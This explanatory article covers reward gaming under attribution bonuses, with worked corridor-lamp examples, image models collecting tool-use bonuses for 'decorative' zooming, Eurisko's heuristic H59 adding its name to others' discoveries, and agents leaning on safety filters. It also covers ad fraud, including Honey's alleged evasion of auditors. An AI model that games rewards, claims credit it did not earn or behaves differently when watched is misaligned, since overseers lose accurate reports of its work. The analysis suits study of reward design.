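# Gaming of attribution rewards: when an agent is paid for what another controller did

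## Attribution bonuses, second controllers and a worked example

An attribution reward is a reward that an agent receives when a rule credits an outcome to the agent's own action. A salesperson's commission is one example, and some of the rewards engineers use to train software are others. A second controller is anything other than the agent that can bring about the same outcome, such as another agent, a safety filter, an automatic device or a person. If the rule doesn't separate the agent's work from the second controller's, the agent can game the reward by acting, letting the second controller produce the outcome, and collecting the reward for something it didn't cause.

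The problem has no settled name and is not an established field of study. Relevant work is scattered across reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards), the economics of teams and the measurement of advertising.

### Reward, policy and credit

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, for each state. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) takes the underlying assumption from the standard textbook, that a goal can be expressed as maximising a sum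 of rewards. It also warns that a poorly defined reward can lead to unintended behaviour.

Rewards often come late. In chess, the simple example used by Maisonhaute and colleagues, the reward comes only at the end, after dozens of moves, and a player who wins on move 60 may have won because of move 12. Working out which actions deserve the reward is the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky and treats credit as the influence of an action on an outcome. In the survey's example game, the agent chooses between two actions at every step, but only its first choice determines whether it receives a reward of 1. Every later action is optimal, but none contributes to the outcome, because any alternative would have led to the same result.

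When several controllers share an environment, it can also be unclear which of them produced an outcome. In *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025) call this structural credit assignment, which means dividing an outcome among agents or components. They use temporal credit assignment for linking actions to delayed rewards. They point out that the two problems become entangled when every agent receives the same reward, since a learner sees only the shared reward and has to guess both when it was earned and by whom. In teams of language models, more things might deserve credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) includes roles, messages, tool calls and even the decision to start another agent.

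An agent may correctly identify the only one of its own actions that could have produced an outcome, yet be wrong to credit that action because another controller produced the outcome. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) includes a simple model of this situation, though its subject is blame rather than bonuses. One agent steers a figure across a grid towards a goal cell, and another can override the steering with the best available move, but incurs a penalty for doing so. If the figure reaches the goal after an override, the steering agent's last choice did not get it there.

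### What the bonus pays for

An attribution bonus is a reward that an agent gets only when an outcome follows its own action closely enough. Write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The bonus for step $t$ is then

$$B_t = \mathbf{1}[\text{the agent acted at } t]\times\mathbf{1}[\text{the outcome occurred at some step from } t \text{ to } t+k].$$

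The number $k$ is the attribution window, the time after an action during which an outcome still counts as the agent's. A longer window takes in more of what other controllers do. The formula checks only that the action took place and that the outcome came within the window, not whether the action caused the outcome. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists several properties that a credit rule should have. One of them, admissibility, is that actions which did not cause the outcome receive zero credit. The attribution bonus lacks this property, because an action that did nothing earns the full 1 whenever the outcome occurs within the window.

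Engineers have built bonuses like this. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained a model that answers questions about images and can zoom into part of an image before it answers. Their reward has a part for a correct answer, a part for proper formatting, and a bonus that the model gets only if the answer is correct and it zoomed at least once. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes that bonus as 1 if the answer was right, times 1 if the number of tool calls was above zero. This is $B_t$ with the whole attempt as the window. The parallel is imperfect because the rival cause here is the model's own ability to answer from the full image, not a separate controller. The rule is the same, though, and it can still reward a zoom that did not contribute to the correct answer.

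Designers have good reasons for such bonuses. One is that ordinary rewards are sparse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes language-model agents that take anything from ten to over a hundred turns and then receive a single success-or-failure signal, which carries little information about which step, tool call or agent was responsible. A bonus tied to a particular action gives the learner more immediate feedback. Another reason is that agents working for a joint reward cannot tell how much they contributed to it, and some grow complacent. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls this the "lazy agent problem", and rewarding each agent individually looks like the natural remedy. Employers use performance pay for much the same reason, since a wage for effort alone may buy effort that achieves nothing.

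Zheng and colleagues compared their bonus, which rewarded zooming only when the answer was correct, with an unconditional bonus for zooming and with no zooming bonus. With no bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. With the unconditional bonus, it kept zooming, but only minimally. The model scored highest on both tests with the conditional bonus. On V*, a visual search test, it scored 90.1%, against 87.4% with each alternative. On HR-Bench 4K, a set of questions about very large images, it scored 75.1% with the conditional bonus, 72.1% with the unconditional one and 53.4% with none.

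That last figure is weaker evidence for the bonus than it looks, because it is well below the 68.8% that the model scored before any of this training. Something beyond the lack of zooming seems to have gone wrong in the run without a bonus, since a version that learned to reason in text alone reached 75.4% on the same questions. On the still larger images of HR-Bench 8K, the text-only version scored 60.8%, against 72.6% with zooming, so zooming probably helped there.

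### The corridor lamp

A small example makes the size of the problem easy to calculate. A dark corridor has a lamp, a switch and a motion sensor. The agent can press the switch, which reduces its reward by 0.05. A press turns the lamp on at once with probability 0.3 and otherwise does nothing. The motion sensor is the second controller. On each of the next five steps, it turns the lamp on with probability 0.2, independently of earlier steps and of the agent's actions. The attribution window is those five steps, so the agent receives a bonus of 1 if it pressed the switch and the lamp came on by the end of the fifth. The lamp is off at the start, and the agent presses the switch once.

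Without a press, the lamp stays dark only if the sensor fails to fire five times in a row, which has probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.328$. The lamp therefore comes on with probability 0.672. With a press, the switch must also fail for the lamp to stay dark. This has probability $0.7 \times 0.328 \approx 0.229$, so the lamp comes on with probability 0.771. Pressing raises the probability that the lamp comes on by about 0.098, and this difference is called lift.

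The bonus, however, is based on the full 0.771. About 87% of the bonus that the agent collects ($0.672/0.771$) is for times when the light would have come on anyway. Collecting a bonus for such an outcome is capture. The following table splits a press into its four possible cases.

| Does the press work? | Does the sensor fire within the window, press or no press? | Probability | Bonus | Would the lamp have come on without the press? |
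|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.098 | 1 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 0.202 | 1 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.471 | 1 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.229 | 0 | No |

The unearned share is 87% if what matters is whether the corridor is lit by the end of the window, which is all the bonus measures. But when the switch works and the sensor would also have fired, the press turns on the lamp sooner than the sensor would have. Someone who cares about getting light early could reasonably say that the agent earned part of that bonus. If only the cases in which the press did nothing count as unearned, the share falls to $0.471/0.771$, about 61%.

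A press earns the agent 0.771 on average, from which 0.05 is deducted, so it nets 0.72. Waiting nets nothing. If a lit corridor is worth 1 to the building's owner, a press is worth 0.098 minus 0.05 to the owner, or a little under 0.05. With these numbers, pressing is the right choice, but only just, and the bonus exaggerates its value about fifteen times.

### Honest error and gaming

A reward can go to the wrong party without any gaming, because learning algorithms routinely misattribute outcomes. According to *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022), the most common method gives credit for an outcome to every action that came before it, whether or not the action helped. An agent that hummed, pressed and then saw light would at first credit the humming too. With enough varied experience, this mistake tends to disappear, because the agent will sometimes hum and see no light.

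Sometimes no quantity of records will do. Zhang proves this with a construction that carries over to the lamp. Say the log shows that the agent pressed on half of all occasions, and that the lamp came on every time. Unknown to anyone who reads the log, the agent pressed exactly when a certain hidden condition held, for instance when one of two circuits was live. Here are two worlds that fit:

- On the occasions when the agent pressed, the lamp would have stayed dark without the press. On the other occasions it would have come on either way. Averaged over all occasions, pressing raises the chance of light by one half.
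- On the occasions when the agent pressed, the lamp would have come on anyway. On the others a press would have switched it off. Averaged over all occasions, pressing lowers the chance of light by one half.

The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor with only the log cannot tell whether pressing helps or hurts, or by how much. Even an honest auditor can therefore credit the agent wrongly.

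Gaming, by contrast, does not require the learner to be mistaken about anything. In the lamp example, pressing the switch does cause the bonus. The agent expects a bonus of 0.77 if it presses and 0 if it does not, and a learner with flawless credit assignment will discover this. If the wire behind the switch is cut, so that a press can never light the lamp, the expected bonus drops only to 0.67. The agent still nets 0.62 per press after the 0.05 penalty for pressing, so it keeps pressing. The fault is in the designer's payment rule, and better learning makes the agent exploit it more reliably.

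The agent can do all this without intending to or knowing that the sensor exists. Its algorithm makes whatever tends to precede high reward more probable. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the usual measure, the expected return of an action, as a statistical correlation that contains only the minimum knowledge needed for control. Calling the result gaming is a judgement about how the behaviour compares with the purpose of the reward, not about the agent's state of mind.

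In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a bonus for calling software tools raised their use on spreadsheet tasks from 0.03 to 0.33 within 23 training steps, while accuracy on held-out tasks did not change. The bonus did not depend on the outcome, so the result shows only that a learner will do what it is rewarded for.

*Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) gives a closer example. It describes another image model trained with the DeepEyes bonus on questions about three-dimensional scenes. At the start, the model zoomed in on the image in about 20% of its attempts. With the bonus, this rose to 100%, and accuracy ended at 59.9%. When only correctness was rewarded, zooming fell to about 2% and accuracy ended at 59.2%. A model that could never zoom, in training or afterwards, reached 58.1%. By the end, every correct answer earned the bonus, although zooming made a difference of only perhaps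 two percentage points. The models were trained separately, so the comparison is rough, but the obvious interpretation is capture on a large scale.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested three models with and without the zoom tool. All three zoomed on more than 94% of questions, but zooming added at most 3.0 points of accuracy and sometimes reduced it. They also repeated the DeepEyes training, during which the model's accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. When the zoomed image did not contain the object in question, the model still claimed to see it in 51.7% of cases at the start of training and in all cases at the end. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of tool use "decorative".

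They blame the training questions, too many of which the model could answer without zooming, and don't single out the bonus. They may be right that the questions are the deeper cause. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, likewise find that most of the improvement in such training comes from the model's unaided ability. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) notes that a reward for the final answer alone already leaves needless calls unpenalized if the answer is right. But leaving calls unpenalized encourages them less than rewarding them does. In both Zheng's and Kim's experiments, zooming almost disappeared without a bonus for it. Zheng and colleagues expected that tying the bonus to a correct answer would discourage unnecessary zooming. This does remove the bonus for zooming before a wrong answer, but a needless zoom still earns the full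 bonus when the model would have answered correctly anyway.

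## How an agent collects a bonus for another controller's work

### The requirement to have acted

The agent in the corridor keeps pressing a dead switch because the owner gives the bonus only after a press, so pressing nets 0.62 and doing nothing earns 0. If the owner instead gave the agent a reward of 1 whenever the lamp came on, whoever lit it, pressing would still net 0.62, but doing nothing would earn 0.67, so the agent would learn to leave the switch alone.

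Both schemes reward the agent for light that the sensor produced. The unconditional bonus doesn't distort the agent's choice, because the agent receives the sensor's share whether or not it presses. If the agent must have acted to get the bonus, it receives that share only when it presses, so the share becomes a reward for pressing.

In general, let $p$ be the probability of the outcome if the agent acts, $q$ the probability if it doesn't, and $c$ the cost of acting. With an unconditional payment of 1, the agent gains by acting when

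$$p - c > q, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p - q > c.$$

This means acting only when the lift exceeds the cost, which is also what an owner who values the outcome at 1 would want. With the attribution bonus, the agent gains by acting whenever $p > c$. This comparison no longer includes the second controller's success rate, $q$, so a useless action earns more when the second controller is better. If the sensor fired with probability 0.5 at each step instead of 0.2, the lamp would come on by itself 97% of the time, and pressing the dead switch would net 0.92.

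For the same reason, the plain attribution bonus gives the agent no incentive to disable the sensor, though rules that subtract a baseline can. The agent benefits from having the sensor work as well as possible and from having acted beforehand. It can arrange this by choosing how often and when it acts, which cases it takes on, what goes into the record and how much of the work it leaves to others.

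### Acting often, and acting at the right moment

The crudest method is to act so often that some action always falls inside the attribution window. Suppose the switch is still dead, the window is five steps long, and the lamp goes out again straight after each lighting. The sensor keeps firing with probability 0.2 at every step, or once in five steps on average. The agent can then cover every firing by pressing the switch once every five steps. For each press, it loses 0.05 and collects an average of one bonus.

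That assumes the owner pays once per lighting. Under the formula for $B_t$, the owner pays once per action, which is worse. An agent that presses at every step expects 0.67 from each press, but there are only 0.2 lightings per step, so the owner pays about 3.4 bonuses for each lighting. Kim and colleagues' image model, which ended up zooming during every attempt, could collect only one bonus per attempt, but it had also ensured that every success included the required action. In click fraud, fake clicks correspond to the presses.

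A larger penalty for each action can make blind pressing unprofitable, but it also makes it worthwhile to predict the sensor. With a penalty of 0.70 per press, an agent that presses blindly loses reward on average, because each press earns an average bonus of only 0.67. Suppose the agent can hear footsteps, and the sensor fires within the window 95% of the time after them. An agent that presses only when it hears footsteps nets an average of 0.25 per press, even though the switch still does nothing.

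Well-timed presses also make the log misleading, because the better the agent predicts the lamp, the more useful its presses look. Suppose the lamp comes on in only 10% of the periods without footsteps. An auditor who compares periods with and without a press will see light in 95% of one group and 10% of the other, and will conclude that the switch works very well, even though it has no effect. An agent that pressed at random times would be easier to catch, because the lamp would come on equally often with and without a press.

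### Choosing cases that would succeed anyway

An agent that can choose where to act has another way to collect the bonus. For example, two corridors have working switches, and pressing either switch lights its corridor's lamp with probability 0.3. Without the agent's help, the sensor turns on the lamp within the window 90% of the time in the busy corridor and 10% of the time in the quiet one. The agent has time for one press.

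| Corridor | Chance of light without a press | Chance of light with a press | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Quiet | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

A press does nine times as much good in the quiet corridor, but the agent goes to the busy one because the expected bonus is higher there. If the outcome would occur without the press with probability $q$, and the switch works with probability $s$, the expected bonus is $q + s(1-q)$. The lift, which is how much the press raises the probability of the outcome, is only $s(1-q)$. As $q$ rises, the bonus goes up and the lift goes down, so the agent ranks the corridors in the wrong order. Limiting the number of presses doesn't help, because the agent saves them for the busy corridor. A doctor who earns a fee for every treated patient who recovers has the same reason to treat people with colds, who would probably recover anyway.

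Zhao and colleagues complained that the people who assembled the training data had given the image models described earlier too many easy questions. An agent that can influence which tasks it receives could give itself too many easy ones.

### Eurisko and heuristic H59

In all these examples, the agent has to act before it knows the outcome. If it can edit the record of who contributed, it can wait for the outcome before acting.

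Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program he built at Stanford to discover new concepts and heuristics, which are rules of thumb for making further discoveries. Eurisko stored each concept and heuristic as an entry with labelled slots. One slot recorded the person or heuristic that had created the entry, and another held its Worth, a rating from 0 to 1000. Ratings changed with experience. When Eurisko spent time looking for analogies to one type of weapon and found little, a rating of how useful that weapon's entry had been to the program fell from 500 to 400. Other things being equal, the program preferred to run heuristics with higher Worth, so Worth worked rather like a reward.

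H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created for itself, and its Worth quickly rose almost to the maximum. Lenat was excited, but he could not see at first what H59 was doing so well. When he monitored it closely, he found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture appeared with high Worth.

The second controllers here were the heuristics that produced the conjectures, and H59 got credit by putting its name on the list instead of contributing. H59 also ran less risk than an agent pressing a dead switch, because the light may stay off after a press, whereas H59 signed only conjectures that already had a high rating.

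Lenat found this sort of trick particularly hard to prevent because heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the program could not modify. That is a sensible defence against forged entries, but it would not stop an agent that presses when it hears footsteps, because every entry in that agent's log is true.

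Lenat describes H59 in one paragraph, as an anecdote about a strange bug, and gives no logs or formula for how a listed discoverer gained Worth. The anecdote shows that a program can arrive at this kind of capture by accident, but not how often that would happen.

Lenat also had to divide credit between himself and his program, Eurisko, which designed the fleet that won a national wargame tournament in 1981. While preparing for it, he reviewed Eurisko's output after about every twelve hours of computing, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding ones he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. If so, removing either would have lost the tournament, which doesn't by itself favour 60/40 over any other split.

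### Leaving the hard part to a safety filter

An agent can also do its own job carelessly if another controller will correct its mistakes. Language models working as a team can do this to one another, but safe reinforcement learning offers a simpler example. There, a safety filter, or shield, checks the agent's actions and prevents unsafe ones. Some shields give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while others let it propose any action and replace unsafe proposals.

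*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank with an inflow valve. Up to two litres a second can flow in, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Suppose the agent proposes to open it at 95 litres. The shield keeps it closed, the tank does not overflow, and the environment returns a reward. The agent can learn from that reward about keeping the valve closed, the action that took place. It is less clear what the agent should learn about its proposal to open the valve.

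Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two update rules:

- **Punish the proposal.** The agent assigns a negative reward to the action it proposed, and so learns that the action is unsafe without ever causing an accident.
- **Credit the proposal.** The agent assigns to its proposal the reward that the shield's replacement earned.

The shield has to stay on after training, whether the agent is punished for proposing unsafe actions or credited for the shield's corrections. Punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions. Crediting makes unsafe proposals likely in the final policy, because the agent never has to learn to avoid them.

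Crediting differs slightly from an attribution bonus. The bonus for pressing the switch rewards the agent more for a useless action than for doing nothing, whereas crediting gives the same reward for an unsafe proposal as for the safe action that replaces it. Crediting therefore neither encourages nor discourages unsafe proposals.

Crediting has practical advantages. In one of Alshiekh's experiments, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid in order, without hitting a wall or a moving opponent. In some versions the robot proposed one action, and in others it ranked three and the shield took the first safe one. Only the version with three ranked actions and no punishment found the best route. Every version with punishment settled on a worse route. The version with one action and no punishment did not find the best route either, so crediting alone was not enough.

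There is also a proof in its favour. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, treat the filter as part of the agent's environment. If the agent proposes action $a$ in state $s$, the filter executes $\phi(s,a)$, and the agent receives

$$r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a)).$$

This is the crediting rule written as an equation. The filter in their proof is "perfect", meaning that it blocks every action after which failure might become unavoidable and changes no other action. Such a filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best filtered policy is at least as good as the best safe one. It can't be better, because the actions that take place are safe whatever the agent proposes. An agent that learns the best policy with the filter on will therefore perform as well as the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays on.

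Recent systems rely on that condition. *FAITH* (2026) adjusts the probabilities of the agent's proposed actions based on the returns earned after filtering. It puts no safety term in the task reward and deploys the policy with its filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment.

### What happens when the filter is gone

The guarantee covers the agent and the filter together, but not the agent alone. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of what an agent can do alone, using a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. The filter, called a shield, estimates how likely each move is to end in a collision and blocks moves that are too risky.

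They trained four agents for 270,000 steps each. One had no shield, and one had a shield that simply blocked risky moves. The other two had shields that also imposed a penalty of 100 for each blocked move, one with a strict limit of 1% on the risk of collision and one with a loose limit of 50%. Each agent then played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without any. These are the wins for agents whose rewards encouraged them to cut off their opponent:

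| Training | Wins with the shield on | Wins with the shield off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 | 43 |
| Shield, no penalty | 906 | 698 | 208 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 919 | 776 | 143 |
| Loose shield with penalties | 925 | 741 | 184 |

With the shield on, the agents won almost equally often. A bonus for every win would have given them all about the same reward, although the shield accounted for 208 of one agent's wins and 43 of another's. This difference appeared only when Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield. Each agent played 1,000 games, so luck during play cannot explain gaps this large, though luck during training might explain some of them.

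The experiment does not directly test the crediting rule, because its shield blocked risky moves instead of replacing them. The agent without penalties therefore never received undeserved credit for a risky move, but it also never learned what such a move leads to. Crediting would presumably leave an agent no better informed, since its risky proposals would earn the rewards of safe moves.

Penalties recovered only part of the loss. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early to be very informative, because it follows a move that could later lead to a collision, not the collision itself. They also trained agents that earned no bonus for cutting off the opponent and concentrated on apples. With the strict limit, penalties made these agents considerably safer, but the agent trained without a shield still had fewer collisions.

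The size of the penalty may matter too. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If such a filter limits a robot to one metre per second, proposed speeds of 1.1 and 10 both become 1 and earn the same return, which they call action aliasing. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) explains that once the filter falls back on a fixed safe action, the outcome no longer depends on the agent's policy, so the agent gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention.

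A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. The proposal of 10 is then penalized far more than the proposal of 1.1, and the agent can learn in which direction to change. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained this way often did better than agents with a constant penalty or none. The Snake experiments used a constant penalty, and a choice between corridors has no obvious distance to measure, so those results do not show how well a proportional penalty would prepare an agent to work without its filter.

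The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, a learned model that predicts future reward, on the executed action and not only on the unsafe action the agent proposed. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) notes that a shield that replaces actions after the agent has chosen works with any learning algorithm but may bias what the agent learns. Restricting the choice beforehand requires an algorithm that can handle a restricted list of actions, and the agent gets no experience of the actions the shield removed.

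*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that designers may discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, though it also recommends a run-time shield for policies that have no safety guarantee. The Snake results are a reason for caution about discarding the shield, because an agent's performance with a shield is very weak evidence of how it will perform without one.

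How much an agent relies on its filter probably also depends on what the filter does when it overrides an action. The policies in *Turning Safety into Competence* learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. That makes sense if an override slows the agent down, as an emergency stop would. Pranger and Könighofer let the user choose the replacement action, which can be a fixed action such as braking, or the safe action with the highest predicted reward. The second option interferes less with the agent's task, so the agent also loses less by proposing an unsafe action.

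## The case for crediting by time, and how attribution windows are exploited

### Why anyone would credit by time

The corridor's owner needs only two log entries to pay the attribution bonus, the time of the press and the time the lamp came on. To find out what the press changed, the owner would also have to estimate how often the corridor would have been lit without it. That takes a model of the sensor, or an experiment in which the agent sometimes doesn't press. A timing rule takes far less work, and both sides can check the bonus without accepting the other's guess about what would have happened.

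The rule is also nearly right in some settings. Suppose the sensor fired with probability 0.01 per step instead of 0.2, and the owner counted only the first step after a press. The light would then come on after 30.7% of presses, and it would have come on anyway only 1% of the time. About 3% of the bonus would be unearned, compared with 87% in the original corridor. When effects are quick and rival causes are rare, an event coming straight after an action is good evidence that the action caused it.

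### Discounting and eligibility traces

Reinforcement learning itself spreads credit by time. One device is discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. The return that follows an action at step $t$ is

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, delaying a reward by ten steps cuts its weight to about a third.

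The other device is the eligibility trace, a score that the algorithm keeps for each action in each state. The score goes up by 1 when the agent takes that action in that state, and is then multiplied at every step by $\gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is another number between 0 and 1. When things turn out better or worse than predicted, the algorithm adjusts its estimate of every recent action in proportion to the action's score. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.8, an action from three steps ago gets about half the adjustment that the latest action gets. A trace is thus a kind of attribution window that fades out gradually.

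Neither device checks for causes, but this does little lasting harm because the algorithm compares actions with each other. If the switch is dead and the owner rewards the agent whenever the lamp comes on, whether or not the agent pressed, the sensor raises the average reward for pressing and for waiting equally, so its effect cancels out. It does add noise, because the lamp may or may not come on in any one try. With enough tries the agent still gets the right answer, but it would need about 700 of each action before the 0.05 penalty for a press showed up as a difference of two standard errors.

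When $\lambda$ is below 1, the algorithm relies partly on its own earlier predictions, so early errors persist for a while. They die out if the algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every state, keeps trying every action and gradually makes smaller adjustments, but there is no such guarantee with a neural network. Discounting is harmless only if the designer prefers early rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent will take a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 ten steps later, even if the designer would prefer the larger reward.

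A window in the attribution bonus is different because it changes which policy is best. The agent now collects the sensor's share only when it presses the dead switch, so another 700 tries will only strengthen its tendency to press it.

### How long should the window be?

If the switch is dead, the chance of an unearned bonus is $1 - 0.8^k$, the chance that the sensor fires at least once in a window of $k$ steps. The table compares this with the working switch, which lights the lamp 30% of the time.

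| Window | Chance of a bonus, dead switch | Chance of a bonus, working switch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 5 steps | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 10 steps | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

A shorter window produces fewer unearned bonuses and makes useful presses easier to tell from useless ones. With a one-step window, an owner could raise the penalty for each press to 0.30, and the agent would stop pressing dead switches but keep pressing working ones. With a ten-step window, the penalty would have to be between 0.89 and 0.92 to have the same effect.

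But a short window also misses slow effects. Suppose a switch always works but takes three steps to light the lamp. With a one-step window, pressing it earns an average of 0.20, all of it from the sensor, the same as pressing a dead switch. With a penalty of 0.30 per press, the agent would not press the switch even though it always works.

A short window works against agents that collect by luck, but it doesn't stop an agent that times its presses, like the one that listened for footsteps. With a camera that shows people approaching one step before the sensor fires, and the same 95% accuracy, such an agent nets 0.90 per press of the dead switch at the original cost of 0.05, and 0.65 at a cost of 0.30. Even the 0.65 is more than the 0.62 it could make by pressing blindly with a five-step window.

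### Last-touch attribution in advertising

Advertising is the best-documented case of this, because advertisers have paid by timing rules for years and some of the disputes have gone to court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026) describes how affiliate marketing, one branch of advertising, works. A blogger or video maker, called an affiliate, recommends a product and links to the shop. When a reader clicks the link, their browser stores a cookie, a small file containing the affiliate's ID. The cookie stays until it expires or another affiliate's ID replaces it. At checkout, the shop reads the ID and pays that affiliate a commission of up to 40% of the price.

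This is last-touch attribution, or last-click attribution when only clicks count. The cookie's lifetime is the attribution window, the link is the switch, and anything else that might have led the reader to buy is a second controller. One advantage is that the shop pays only one commission per sale, however many affiliates were involved. But the most recent affiliate gets all of it, even if someone else persuaded the reader to buy.

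The large platforms use similar rules in the reports that advertisers use to judge their spending. Meta's *Attribution Model*, updated in March 2026, describes a test version of a tool for advertisers of games played on Meta's own services. By default, the tool credits an ad if a player clicked it and started playing within a day. It also has a seven-day window for clicks and a one-day window for people who saw the ad without clicking. The latest ad gets the credit, except that a click always takes priority over a view.

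These windows cover only the start of play. After that, the tool counts the player's spending for up to 180 days. If someone clicks one ad on 1 March and another on 8 March, then spends $10 on 15 March, the tool adds $10 to each ad's revenue. Meta warns advertisers not to add such figures together. An advertiser that did so would count the same $10 twice, much as an owner might pay several bonuses when the lamp was lit only once.

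AdExchanger's *The Mobile App Space Needs Standards*, an undated trade article, shows how hard it is to choose a window for ads that promote phone apps. Most of the firms that measure these ads credited a click with any installation in the following week, which one consultant called arbitrary. Facebook's window at the time was 28 days. One measurement company, Adjust, found that about 90% of downloads in an average campaign came within an hour. On that figure, the rest of the week adds few genuine results and leaves plenty of time for people to install the app for reasons of their own.

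However, a one-hour window would not suit every app. The article also reports that dating apps see 85% of their results within hours, while games take 36 hours to reach a similar level and financial apps take about a week. No single window could fit all three, although these figures come from companies that sell measurement and may count results other than downloads.

### Click flooding and click injection

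Click flooding exploits long windows. A fraudster reports huge numbers of fake clicks using the identities of real phones, then waits for some of the owners to install the advertised app on their own. If one phone owner in a thousand installs the app in a given week without seeing an ad, a fraudster who reports one click for each of a million phones will collect about 1,000 commissions with a seven-day window, minus any that go to a later click.

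With a one-hour window, the same million clicks would earn about six commissions. The fraudster could still earn 1,000 by reporting a click for every phone every hour, but that would take 168 million clicks, which is much harder to hide. Flooding also leaves a pattern in the log. Genuine clicks tend to produce installations soon afterwards, whereas installations after fake clicks are spread evenly over the window because the clicks didn't cause them.

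Click injection gets around short windows and avoids that pattern. The fraudster first gets a harmless-looking app onto someone's phone. When that app detects that the phone is downloading another app, it reports a click on an ad for the new app, just before the owner first opens it. That click becomes the last touch, only seconds before the installation counts as complete. The fraudster is in the same position as the agent with the camera, but hardly needs to predict anything because the decisive event has already begun.

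If the app store records when each download began, an advertiser can reject any click that came later, because the click cannot have caused the download. This check would not catch a fraudster who could tell a minute in advance that someone was about to install an app and sent the click before the download began.

### Cookie stuffing

Affiliates can do something similar on the web through cookie stuffing, which means placing their own cookies in the browsers of people who never chose to follow their links. Shawn Hogan and Brian Dunning, two of the biggest earners in eBay's affiliate programme, arranged for eBay cookies to load when people visited certain web pages, without any click on an eBay ad. Many people shop at eBay anyway, and when one of these visitors did so before the cookie expired, eBay paid a commission. Both men pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in 2014 federal judges in California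 sentenced Hogan to five months in prison and Dunning to fifteen.

Honey is a browser extension that looks for coupons when a shopper is about to pay. PayPal bought it in 2020 for $4 billion, and a group of affiliates is now suing PayPal. They allege that when a shopper clicked on Honey's pop-up at checkout, the extension briefly opened a hidden tab that replaced the affiliate's ID with Honey's. They say that until at least December 2024, this happened even if Honey had found no coupon, and even if the shopper had clicked only to dismiss the pop-up. No court has yet tested these claims at trial.

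Affiliate networks, which connect shops with affiliates, have a "stand-down" rule against this, which requires an extension to leave the sale alone if another affiliate's ID is already present. The affiliates allege that Honey obeyed the rule mainly when it suspected the user was an auditor. PPC Land's *Honey loses 7,000 merchants as judge lets creator lawsuit proceed* (2026) lists the signals Honey allegedly used, including the user's account age and whether the browser had ever visited an affiliate network's website. If this is true, an auditor who tested the extension would have learned very little about how it treated ordinary shoppers.

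In November 2025, Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed an earlier version of the complaint. She agreed with PayPal that the affiliates had traced their losses only to last-click attribution, which PayPal does not control, and had not shown that their contracts entitled them to the commissions. The affiliates' new complaint added contract terms and two test purchases. In both tests, their expert clicked an affiliate's link to the computer maker Dell and bought something. The affiliate received a commission on one purchase but nothing on the other, for which the expert also used Honey. On 22 June 2026, the judge allowed every claim to proceed.

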